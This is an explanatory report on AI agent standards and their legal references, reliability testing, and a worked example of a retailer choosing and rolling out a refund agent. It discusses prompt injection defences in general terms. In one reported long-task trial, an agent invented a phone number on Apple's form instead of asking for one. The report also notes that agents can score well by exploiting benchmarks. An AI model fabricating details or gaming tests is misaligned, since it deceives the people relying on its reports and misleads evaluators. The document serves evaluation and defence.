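A guideline on running trials can last much longer than the result of any one trial. Doctors have used random assignment for decades, whereas the retailer's result describes one version of one agent. The retailer might spend two months planning the trial, one running it and another analysing it, and the seller could replace the model in that time. If the retailer freezes the agent's version, the result may describe a product it can no longer buy, but if it accepts updates during the trial, the 10 points become an average over several versions of the agent.

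### Wording that ages slowly

Some requirements last longer because they state a result and leave the method open. For example, a standard could tell a retailer to install a filter that removes instructions from customers' messages, or it could require that nothing a customer writes can make the agent pay a refund that the shop's policy forbids. The filter requirement becomes bad advice as soon as attackers learn to get past filters, but the refund requirement still makes sense.

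In the 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues warn that new defences often look powerful, but researchers quickly break them with attacks the designers had not foreseen. Their own list of techniques, which includes filters and prompts that help a model tell trusted text from untrusted text, will therefore need regular updates. They also suggest designing a system on the assumption that prompt injection is possible whenever the model reads untrusted text, and this broader advice will probably last longer. For example, a payment service can enforce its own refund limit, which applies however the attack works.

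In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic Kurt Gödel used for his incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. A standard based on this reasoning would require a company to keep testing and improving its defences rather than install a fixed set. The October practices for incidents take a similar approach, and NIST, NSA and CISA expect new technical solutions to keep changing how operators carry them out.

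Requirements about results are harder to audit than requirements for specific safeguards. An auditor can confirm in minutes that a filter is running, but to confirm that no customer can trick the agent, the auditor has to choose attacks, run them and decide how many failures are acceptable. A second auditor might choose differently. Requirements about results also help a small retailer less, because it still has to work out what to buy or build.

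Groups concerned about particular harms often want firmer wording. EPIC (2026), a US privacy organisation, joined 17 other civil society groups in commenting on NIST's draft guideline for benchmark evaluations. They asked NIST to make civil rights principles explicit requirements and to encourage separate benchmarks for areas such as housing and lending. A lender given only a general instruction to choose a suitable test could comply without checking for racial bias.

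A document can also standardise how people design tests. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) was open for comment from 7 August to 6 October. "TEVV" stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. According to the American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the framework has four stages and helps organisations build their own assessments instead of relying on one common test. Such a method would not become obsolete if a single benchmark stopped being useful. But a buyer can't compare results from two sellers who each built their own test.

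#### Degrees of autonomy

The definition of an agent can become outdated too. In the 2025 taxonomy, an agent is software that repeatedly prompts a model, uses the output to do something such as call a function, and feeds the result into the next prompt. The October 2026 practices define it as a system that can receive information from its environment and act on its own towards a specified goal. Such a system typically has at least one generative model and a scaffold, and may contain several smaller agents. The newer definition should survive a change in design because it depends mostly on what agents do, whereas the older one depends on how engineers build them. But it is also harder to say what the newer definition excludes, since it could cover a thermostat without the detail about typical components.

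One alternative is to place agents on scales such as autonomy, as Tabassi and colleagues prefer. A standard for refund agents could attach stricter rules to greater autonomy:

| What the agent may do | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Draft refunds for a clerk to approve | Keep a record of each draft and decision |
| Pay up to $100 by itself | Also enforce the limit in the payment service |
| Pay any amount and consult other companies' agents | Also have staff on call who can stop it at any hour |

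When the retailer gives its system more authority, the stricter rules apply automatically, and nobody has to argue about whether the system has become an "agent".

But the retailer and its auditor may disagree about which row applies. If a clerk approves every refund but spends only two seconds on each, the agent is in practice deciding refunds, even though it officially only drafts them. A seller also has a reason to claim the lowest level it can.

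The scale itself can become outdated. Tabassi and colleagues cite projections that agents, which could then work on a task for hours, may work for a week at a stretch within a few years. If the top level of a scale began at eight hours without supervision, most new agents might soon reach it, and the scale would no longer distinguish careful deployments from reckless ones.

#### Details in an annex

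Drafters can put lasting requirements in the main text and the details in an annex. For example, the main text might require access tokens to expire as soon as the task allows, and the annex might give a suggested maximum of 15 minutes. If attackers learn to use stolen tokens faster, the drafters need to change only the number.

Putting requirements in an annex saves time only if someone can change the annex separately. In an ISO/IEC standard, an annex of requirements is part of the standard, and amending it takes another vote. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework avoids this problem by keeping its examples and its references to other documents online, apart from the main text. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend some of its annexes without passing a new law.

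An auditor then needs to know which version of the annex applied on a given day. If the retailer set its tokens to expire after 15 minutes in March and the annex changed the limit to five in April, a March log showing 15-minute tokens is not evidence of a violation. Important decisions can also end up in the annex, the part of the document that gets the least scrutiny. A seemingly technical change to one number there can force every small retailer to buy a new login system.

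### When a law points to a standard

Lawmakers often refer to a standard instead of writing technical rules themselves. A dated reference names one edition, such as ISO/IEC 42001:2023, while an undated reference means whichever edition is latest.

With a dated reference, which cites a specific edition of a standard, companies know exactly which text applies, and lawmakers have had a chance to read it. But the law can become outdated along with that edition. When a US federal agency makes an outside standard part of a regulation, only the edition the agency approved applies, and the agency has to amend the regulation to adopt a newer one.

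An undated reference to a standard stays current, but it lets the body that revises the standard change a company's legal position. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, has a defence for companies that discover a violation through internal review. One condition is that the company substantially follows the "most recent version" of NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. The profile is a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST has instructions to revise for political reasons. A March presentation (NIST, 2026) lists a direction to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. If NIST made similar changes to the profile, the condition for the Texas defence would change without a vote in the state legislature.

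#### Europe's harmonised standards

The EU's AI Act relies on *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A company can comply in another way, but it must then demonstrate that it meets those requirements.

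The Commission asked the standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver the AI standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In October 2025, a draft on quality management became the first to reach public enquiry. That month the standards bodies also agreed to let delayed drafts skip the final vote if the enquiry went well. In November, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. A refund agent would normally fall outside those rules.

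Postponement spares companies from building a compliance system and then rebuilding it once the standard is published, but it leaves job applicants without the law's protection for longer. It also rewards delay, since a company that dislikes the rules gains time whenever its experts hold up the drafting.

The EU took a quicker route for developers of general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. For the most capable models, the code asks for evaluations that are valid and that others can reproduce, but it doesn't name a benchmark. This was probably wise, since the drafters might have chosen SWE-bench Verified, the leading coding test at the time, which OpenAI abandoned the following February. But two developers can both follow the code and still use tests too different to compare their results.

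#### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework describing how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. They must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days. The law doesn't say which standards to use, so it won't become outdated when a standard does. New York's RAISE Act will also require published frameworks from January 2027.

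Illinois has gone further with a law, signed in July 2026, that requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Auditors need a fixed text to check against. They can use the developer's own framework, but the developer chooses its wording. It is harder to show that a developer broke a promise to "conduct appropriate testing" than a promise to rerun a named set of attacks before every release, so audits may give cautious lawyers a reason to make frameworks vaguer.

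### The case for and against frequent revision

NIST's 2025 taxonomy, its main reference on attacks, gave agents two paragraphs when developers were already using them, which is a good argument for faster revision. A standard that is revised slowly can also do harm if a company treats compliance as proof of safety and stops looking for newer threats. Faster publishers can respond within months, as OWASP did with a separate list of agent risks.

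Each revision costs money for companies that have to comply, because they must read the new text, compare it with the old one, change their systems and collect new evidence. Much of this work doesn't depend on a company's size, so it costs a company with one engineer nearly as much as it costs a bank. A new edition can also undo recent work. MCP's maintainers added support for sending several messages in one batch in March 2025 and removed it in June, so a developer who had promptly adopted the feature had to abandon it. MCP programs reduce this problem by agreeing on a version when they connect, which lets newer software keep supporting older editions.

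Certification slows updates further. After ISO published the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, certified companies had three years to switch to it. If ISO revised the standard every year and kept the three-year transition period, certificates for several editions could be valid at once, and a buyer would have to ask which edition a seller's certificate covered. A shorter transition period would avoid this, but auditors would have to reassess every certified company more often.

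Frequent revision also favours organisations that can take part every time. In spring 2026, NIST had three comment deadlines within 24 days: 9 March for agent security, 31 March for benchmark evaluations and 2 April for agent identity. A large software company can assign a different team to each, but a small retailer would probably miss all three. Regular participants can also steer a standard towards features their own products already include. Longer comment periods give other organisations more chance to take part, but the text is then older when it appears.

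Guidance written quickly may also cover less. The ten NAAIMES members listed by UK AISI turned a first list of agreed practices into a full guide in only five months, but they left out tests of agents, where practice was least settled.

Nobody seems to have measured which pace of revision works best. A 2026 report published by NIST only outlines a possible way to judge whether an AI standard meets its goals, such as encouraging innovation, reducing harm and earning public trust. Measuring the effect of faster revision would be even harder, because the subjects that need frequent updates are also those where new threats appear most often.

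For agents, a reasonable compromise is to keep the main requirements unchanged for several years and update the technical details once a year, on a date announced in advance. Companies could then budget for the work, and small firms could save their comments for one consultation. The publisher would still need a quick way to withdraw dangerous advice between updates. For example, if researchers found that a recommended token setting let thieves issue refunds, retailers should hear about it before the next annual update.

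## Using standards and scores to decide on a deployment

The retailer has to choose a refund agent even though the standards are unfinished and many public scores are unreliable. Standards can help it limit what any agent can do, and public scores can help it decide which agents to try. To choose between those agents, it needs to test them on its own requests.

### Defining the job and its costliest mistakes

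"Handle refunds" is too vague to test. A better description would be "decide return requests on orders from the past 90 days, pay approved refunds of up to $100, and pass everything else to a clerk". The retailer can then list the agent's likely mistakes and estimate what each one costs:

| Mistake | What happens | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pays a refund that the policy forbids | The retailer rarely gets the money back | $60 |
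| Refuses a refund that the customer is owed | The customer complains and a clerk fixes it | $10 |
| Passes an easy request to a clerk | The clerk decides it | $4 |
| Shows one customer another's details | Legal trouble and lost trust | Too serious to average with the rest |

MLCommons, an engineering consortium that develops AI tests, treats the number of acceptable customer service mistakes as a question of cost, since some may be worth accepting if each conversation becomes cheaper. That reasoning works for the first three mistakes, but the retailer should set a firm limit for the privacy breach, because the average cost can stay low even if a rare breach is disastrous.

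The retailer should set its rules for access and record-keeping before it compares agents, because the same rules must apply whichever agent it buys. It can take most of them from existing guidance, including a separate identity for the agent, short-lived tokens, a refund cap in the payment service and a log of every decision. The retailer should write these rules into its contract. The contract should also require the seller to announce any change to the model, scaffold or tools and to keep the old version available for a month. Otherwise the retailer won't know when to test again and will have no old version to return to if the new one is worse.

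### Using public scores to draw up a shortlist

Suppose six companies publish scores for their refund agents on the same version of a customer service benchmark, and two of the agents score 20 points below the rest. A retailer could drop those two and ignore gaps of a few points among the other four, since chance, different scaffolds or faulty tasks could explain them. It could then rule out sellers that charge too much or refuse its contract terms, and test the two or three agents that remain.

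McGregor, Nathani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* that a research benchmark can safely show that an agent cannot do a job, but is not strong evidence that it can, because an agent can score well by exploiting the test. They are too confident about low scores. Nearly half of the original τ-bench airline tasks were faulty, so a capable agent could have done badly on them. This gives deployers a good reason to rule out only the agents that score far below the others.

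### The MLCommons maturity ladder

The ladder grew out of a question much like the retailer's. MLCommons (2025) asked experts to imagine that they were deciding whether to launch an agent that could place an order or issue a refund, and to say what tests they would need. The consortium published the ladder that December. It grades agents on one task at a time:

| Level | Question |
|---|---|
| R0, research grade | Do research benchmarks suggest that the agent may be able to do the task? |
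| R1, capable | Can it do the task in usual circumstances? |
| R2, bounded | Does it stay within the tasks it is meant for? |
| R3, confidential, controlled and robust | Does it protect private information, act at the user's direction and cope with unusual circumstances? |
| R4, secure | Does it resist attacks and misuse? |
| R5, reliable | Does it behave consistently and helpfully, and explain its actions truthfully? |

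A product that meets the threshold at one level can then be tested at the next. MLCommons plans to build the tests for a level only when at least one product seems ready for them, because full testing across thousands of tasks would take too much work. MLCommons would keep the test cases from developers and replace them periodically.

MLCommons illustrates the ladder with fictional agents that order stock for a small shop. InventoryAI scores 95% on a research benchmark that its developer tuned it for, but only 54% at R1, so it goes no further. BodegaBot does well up to R2 but scores 23% for robustness, so it isn't eligible for the security test.

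This order saves money on testing, but it would be risky for a refund agent. Customers can attack the agent on its first day, so the retailer needs to try some attacks before launch, even if the agent still handles unusual requests badly.

The ladder is also too incomplete to help the retailer much. In December 2025, McGregor and colleagues found no agent ready for R1 testing in airline booking, retail orders or phone support, based on how often an agent succeeded four times in a row. They found that only vending-machine management might have justified an R1 test.

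MLCommons doesn't appear to have issued a new version since. A February 2026 copy from McGregor and colleagues still has the V0.1 label, the December date and the same findings. It calls the ladder a "progressive evaluation framework" instead of a "collection of benchmarks". The new term is more accurate while most of the tests don't exist. The benchmark menu on MLCommons' home page, *Better AI for Everyone*, doesn't include the ladder. Agents have improved since the evaluation, so the finding that none was ready for R1 may be out of date.

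### Two finalists on the retailer's own requests

The retailer picks 200 of last month's refund requests at random, removes personal details and loads them into a copy of its shop. A second clerk checks each original decision, because wrong answer keys can distort measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy, as Princeton University warned NIST. The sellers don't see the requests in advance. Each of the two finalists, Agents E and F, runs in its seller's own scaffold and tries every request five times:

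| | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| Requests it got right all five times | 120 | 170 |
| Requests it got right only some of the time | 80, four times out of five each | 10, three times out of five each |
| Requests it got wrong all five times | 0 | 20 |
| Average success | 92% | 88% |
| Success in all five tries | 60% | 85% |

Agent E makes 80 wrong decisions in 1,000 tries and Agent F makes 120, so a leaderboard of average scores would put Agent E first. But the agents make different kinds of mistakes. Fifty of Agent E's are refunds that the policy forbids, while 100 of Agent F's are refusals of refunds that customers were owed.

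Those 100 refusals come from the 20 requests that Agent F always gets wrong. The retailer reads these requests and finds that all 20 involve gift cards and that no other request in the sample does. It can therefore send gift-card requests straight to a clerk. Agent E's mistakes have no such pattern, so the retailer can't tell which of Agent E's decisions to check.

| Cost per 1,000 requests | Agent E | Agent F | Agent F, with clerks handling gift cards |
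|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden refunds, at $60 | $3,000 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Wrong refusals, at $10 | $300 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Requests sent to clerks, at $4 | $0 | $0 | $400 |
| **Total** | **$3,300** | **$2,200** | **$1,600** |

Agent F is the better choice despite its lower score. Having clerks decide all 1,000 requests would cost $4,000, not counting their mistakes. Compared with that, Agent E would save at most $700 before the retailer paid the seller, while Agent F would save $2,400.

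The result depends on the estimated costs, so the retailer should try other estimates. Without the gift-card rule, Agent E would be cheaper if a forbidden refund cost less than about $23; with the rule, that threshold falls to about $3. The $1,700 gap also has a margin of error of about $1,000 either way, if the retailer treats the two agents' results as independent. The retailer found the gift-card pattern in the same requests it used to compare the agents, so it should check the rule on new ones.

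The table probably understates the cost of Agent E's inconsistency. Suppose a customer who isn't owed a refund has a one-in-five chance of getting one each time they ask. If the attempts are independent, a customer who asks five times has a 67% chance of being paid at least once. Honest customers would also have reason to complain if the agent paid one of them and refused another with an identical claim.

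### What research has found about reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide reliability into four dimensions, based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- **Consistency** is whether the agent gets similar results, takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time.
- **Robustness** is whether it still works when a tool fails, data arrives in a new format or a user words the request differently.
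- **Predictability** is whether its stated confidence is a good guide to when it will succeed.
- **Safety** is how often it breaks the rules and how much harm results.

One measure of how consistent an agent's outcomes are on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of tries that succeed. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent E averages 0.74 over the retailer's 200 requests, and Agent F averages 0.95.

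Rabanser and colleagues used twelve such measures on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They tested the models on the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and on 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its work.

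Accuracy rose over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Outcomes remained inconsistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request.

Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate, although they weren't always better at predicting which tasks they would fail. They also broke fewer rules.

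The overall reliability score includes whether an agent takes the same steps in the same order, which hardly matters to a retailer if the refund is correct. The small overall gain may therefore understate progress on what the retailer cares about. The study also used only one scaffold per benchmark. Its newest models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so later models may be more dependable. In December, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) covered a Google DeepMind test of how consistently models answer easy questions correctly. The leading model scored 92.4%, but that test doesn't show how well agents handle long tasks.

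The retailer can't rely on someone else's reliability score either. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, an online summary of the research, warns that the same agent's results vary substantially between benchmarks.

### Failures too rare to show up in a test

Neither finalist revealed a customer's details to someone else during the test. The retailer tries Agent F on another 100 requests and again sees no breach, bringing the total to 300 different cases without one. If the true breach rate is p, the chance of seeing no breach in n cases is (1 − p)^n. With p at 1% and n at 300, that chance is about 5%, so the retailer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%.

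A quick way to get this limit is to divide 3 by the number of cases:

| Cases without a breach | Highest plausible rate | Breaches a year at that rate, with 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 490 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The cases have to differ from one another and resemble real requests. Running 60 requests five times each doesn't count as 300 cases, because an agent that handles a request safely once will probably do so again. A person or a program also has to check every log for breaches.

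This calculation doesn't cover deliberate attacks. A failure that occurs in one request in 10,000 becomes common once attackers share the trick that causes it. MLCommons recommends testing each rule with both ordinary requests and attacks. For example, the retailer could have one tester ask innocently about a relative's order and another pretend to be the relative.

Testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing would take about three billion flight hours without such an error. The retailer can more easily make the breach impossible by limiting the agent's token to the current customer's orders, so that the agent can't look up anyone else's.

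### What a long, real task can reveal

Short test cases also miss problems that appear when an agent works with outside systems for days. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving agents a few long, messy tasks, usually in real settings, and studying the logs closely. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA.

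In one trial, an agent combining Claude Opus 4.6 with the OpenClaw scaffold had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to make a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything for review. Apple approved the app ten days later.

People intervened five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had lost track of its login details. The whole job cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. Nearly all the rest was spent on the agent repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent found a cheaper way to check and cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

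According to the logs, the agent also invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. Apple approved the app anyway, even though it had a sound switch that did nothing. A grader that checked only whether the app was published would have recorded a complete success. A benchmark designer could add a check for invented phone numbers, but only once someone has thought of that problem.

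Benchmarks can also make an agent look less capable than it is. If a test had counted the crash or Apple's security checks as failures, the agent would have scored zero despite doing almost all the work.

One long trial can't rank agents or measure how often they fail, since another run might go differently. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend such trials in addition to benchmarks. The retailer could follow Agent F through a week of returns, including a lost parcel and a courier form that requires a missing reference number. A clerk would be ready to stop the agent, and the retailer would read every log to see whether the agent asked for the number or made one up.

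### Releasing the agent in stages

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to real use. They also argue that an agent needs to be more reliable when nobody reviews its work. One that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant but unacceptable by itself if its failures are unpredictable. The retailer could therefore expand the agent's authority gradually:

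| Stage | What the agent does | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Decides 300 live requests, but clerks make the real decisions without seeing its answers | No privacy breaches, and costs close to the test estimate |
| Drafts | Drafts 500 decisions for clerks to approve | Clerks rarely need to change a draft, and they catch deliberate errors |
| Small payments | Pays refunds of up to $25 on a tenth of requests | No serious errors in 1,000 fully checked decisions |
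| Full job | Pays refunds of up to $100, while clerks handle gift cards | Clerks keep checking a random sample and every complaint |

In the silent trial, clerks decide first so that the agent's answer can't influence them. In the next stage, the retailer mixes a few wrong drafts in with the real ones. If clerks approve the wrong ones, their approval of the other drafts is poor evidence that the agent was right.

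Live use adds evidence about rare failures, but only through the decisions that someone checks. If the agent makes 1,000 decisions and clerks check 100 at random and find no breach, that supports an upper limit of about 3% on the breach rate, not the 0.3% that checking all 1,000 could support. The retailer should also decide in advance which results would send the agent back a stage, because after months of work it will be tempted to excuse a bad one.

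### When to test again

The test results describe one combination of model, scaffold, tools and rules. A change to any of these can make the results out of date, even if the product keeps the same name:

| What changed | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| Model or reasoning setting | The whole test, including attacks |
| Scaffold or prompt | The whole test, including attacks |
| A tool or the format of its data | Every request that uses the tool, and a sample of the others |
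| Returns policy | The affected requests, with corrected answers, and a sample of the others |
| The agent's permissions | The access checks and attacks |
| Nothing that the retailer knows of | A sample every three months |

The last row covers unannounced changes. Rabanser and colleagues recommend regular retesting because the databases, data formats and documents around an agent keep changing, and its performance may decline without anyone noticing.

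The retailer can compare versions request by request. Suppose the new version fails six requests that the old version got right, and fixes none that the old version got wrong. If the update made no real difference, the chance of all six changes going in the same direction would be about 3%. The retailer should keep the old version until it understands why the six requests failed. If the new version reveals a customer's details, even one case should be enough to keep the old version.

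The requests also become less useful over time. Each time the retailer sends the seller a request that the agent failed, the seller can tune the agent to it. The retailer should instead describe the type of failure, keep some requests that it never discusses with the seller, and regularly replace others with recent ones.

### A test that a small shop can afford

A shop with two clerks may have no engineers, no copy of its systems and no budget for thousands of runs. It can't do everything described above, but a smaller test may cost less than it expects. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025) describes 21,730 agent runs that cost about $40,000 in total, or about $1.84 each. At that price, trying two agents three times each on 60 past requests would cost about $660, though prices vary with the model and the task. Someone would also need to prepare the requests, which would take ten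 hours at ten minutes each.

A cheaper version needs no copy of the shop's systems:

1. The shop picks one agent from public scores, price and security, and gives it read-only access to one customer's orders at a time.
2. For a month, the agent drafts a decision on each request after a clerk has made the real one. The clerk records every disagreement and who was right.
3. If the results are good, the agent starts to pay refunds of up to $25, with the cap set in the payment service. The clerk checks a few payments each week.
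4. The shop keeps the 60 requests and reruns 20 of them after any change.

Sixty test requests are too few to rule out a rare failure, since a mistake that never appeared in them could still affect about 5% of requests. The $25 cap on each payment limits how much such a mistake could cost the shop. If the shop gets 60 requests a month and the agent wrongly pays $25 on 5% of them, the shop loses $75 that month. Even if every payment were wrong, it would lose $1,500, as long as the agent can't pay twice for the same request.

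Rerunning 20 requests would almost certainly expose an update that broke 30% of decisions, but would probably miss one that broke 2%. A shop that can afford to lose $75 can accept that risk. But if nobody has time to read 60 drafts, nobody will notice the wrong refunds either, so the shop shouldn't let the agent pay anyone.
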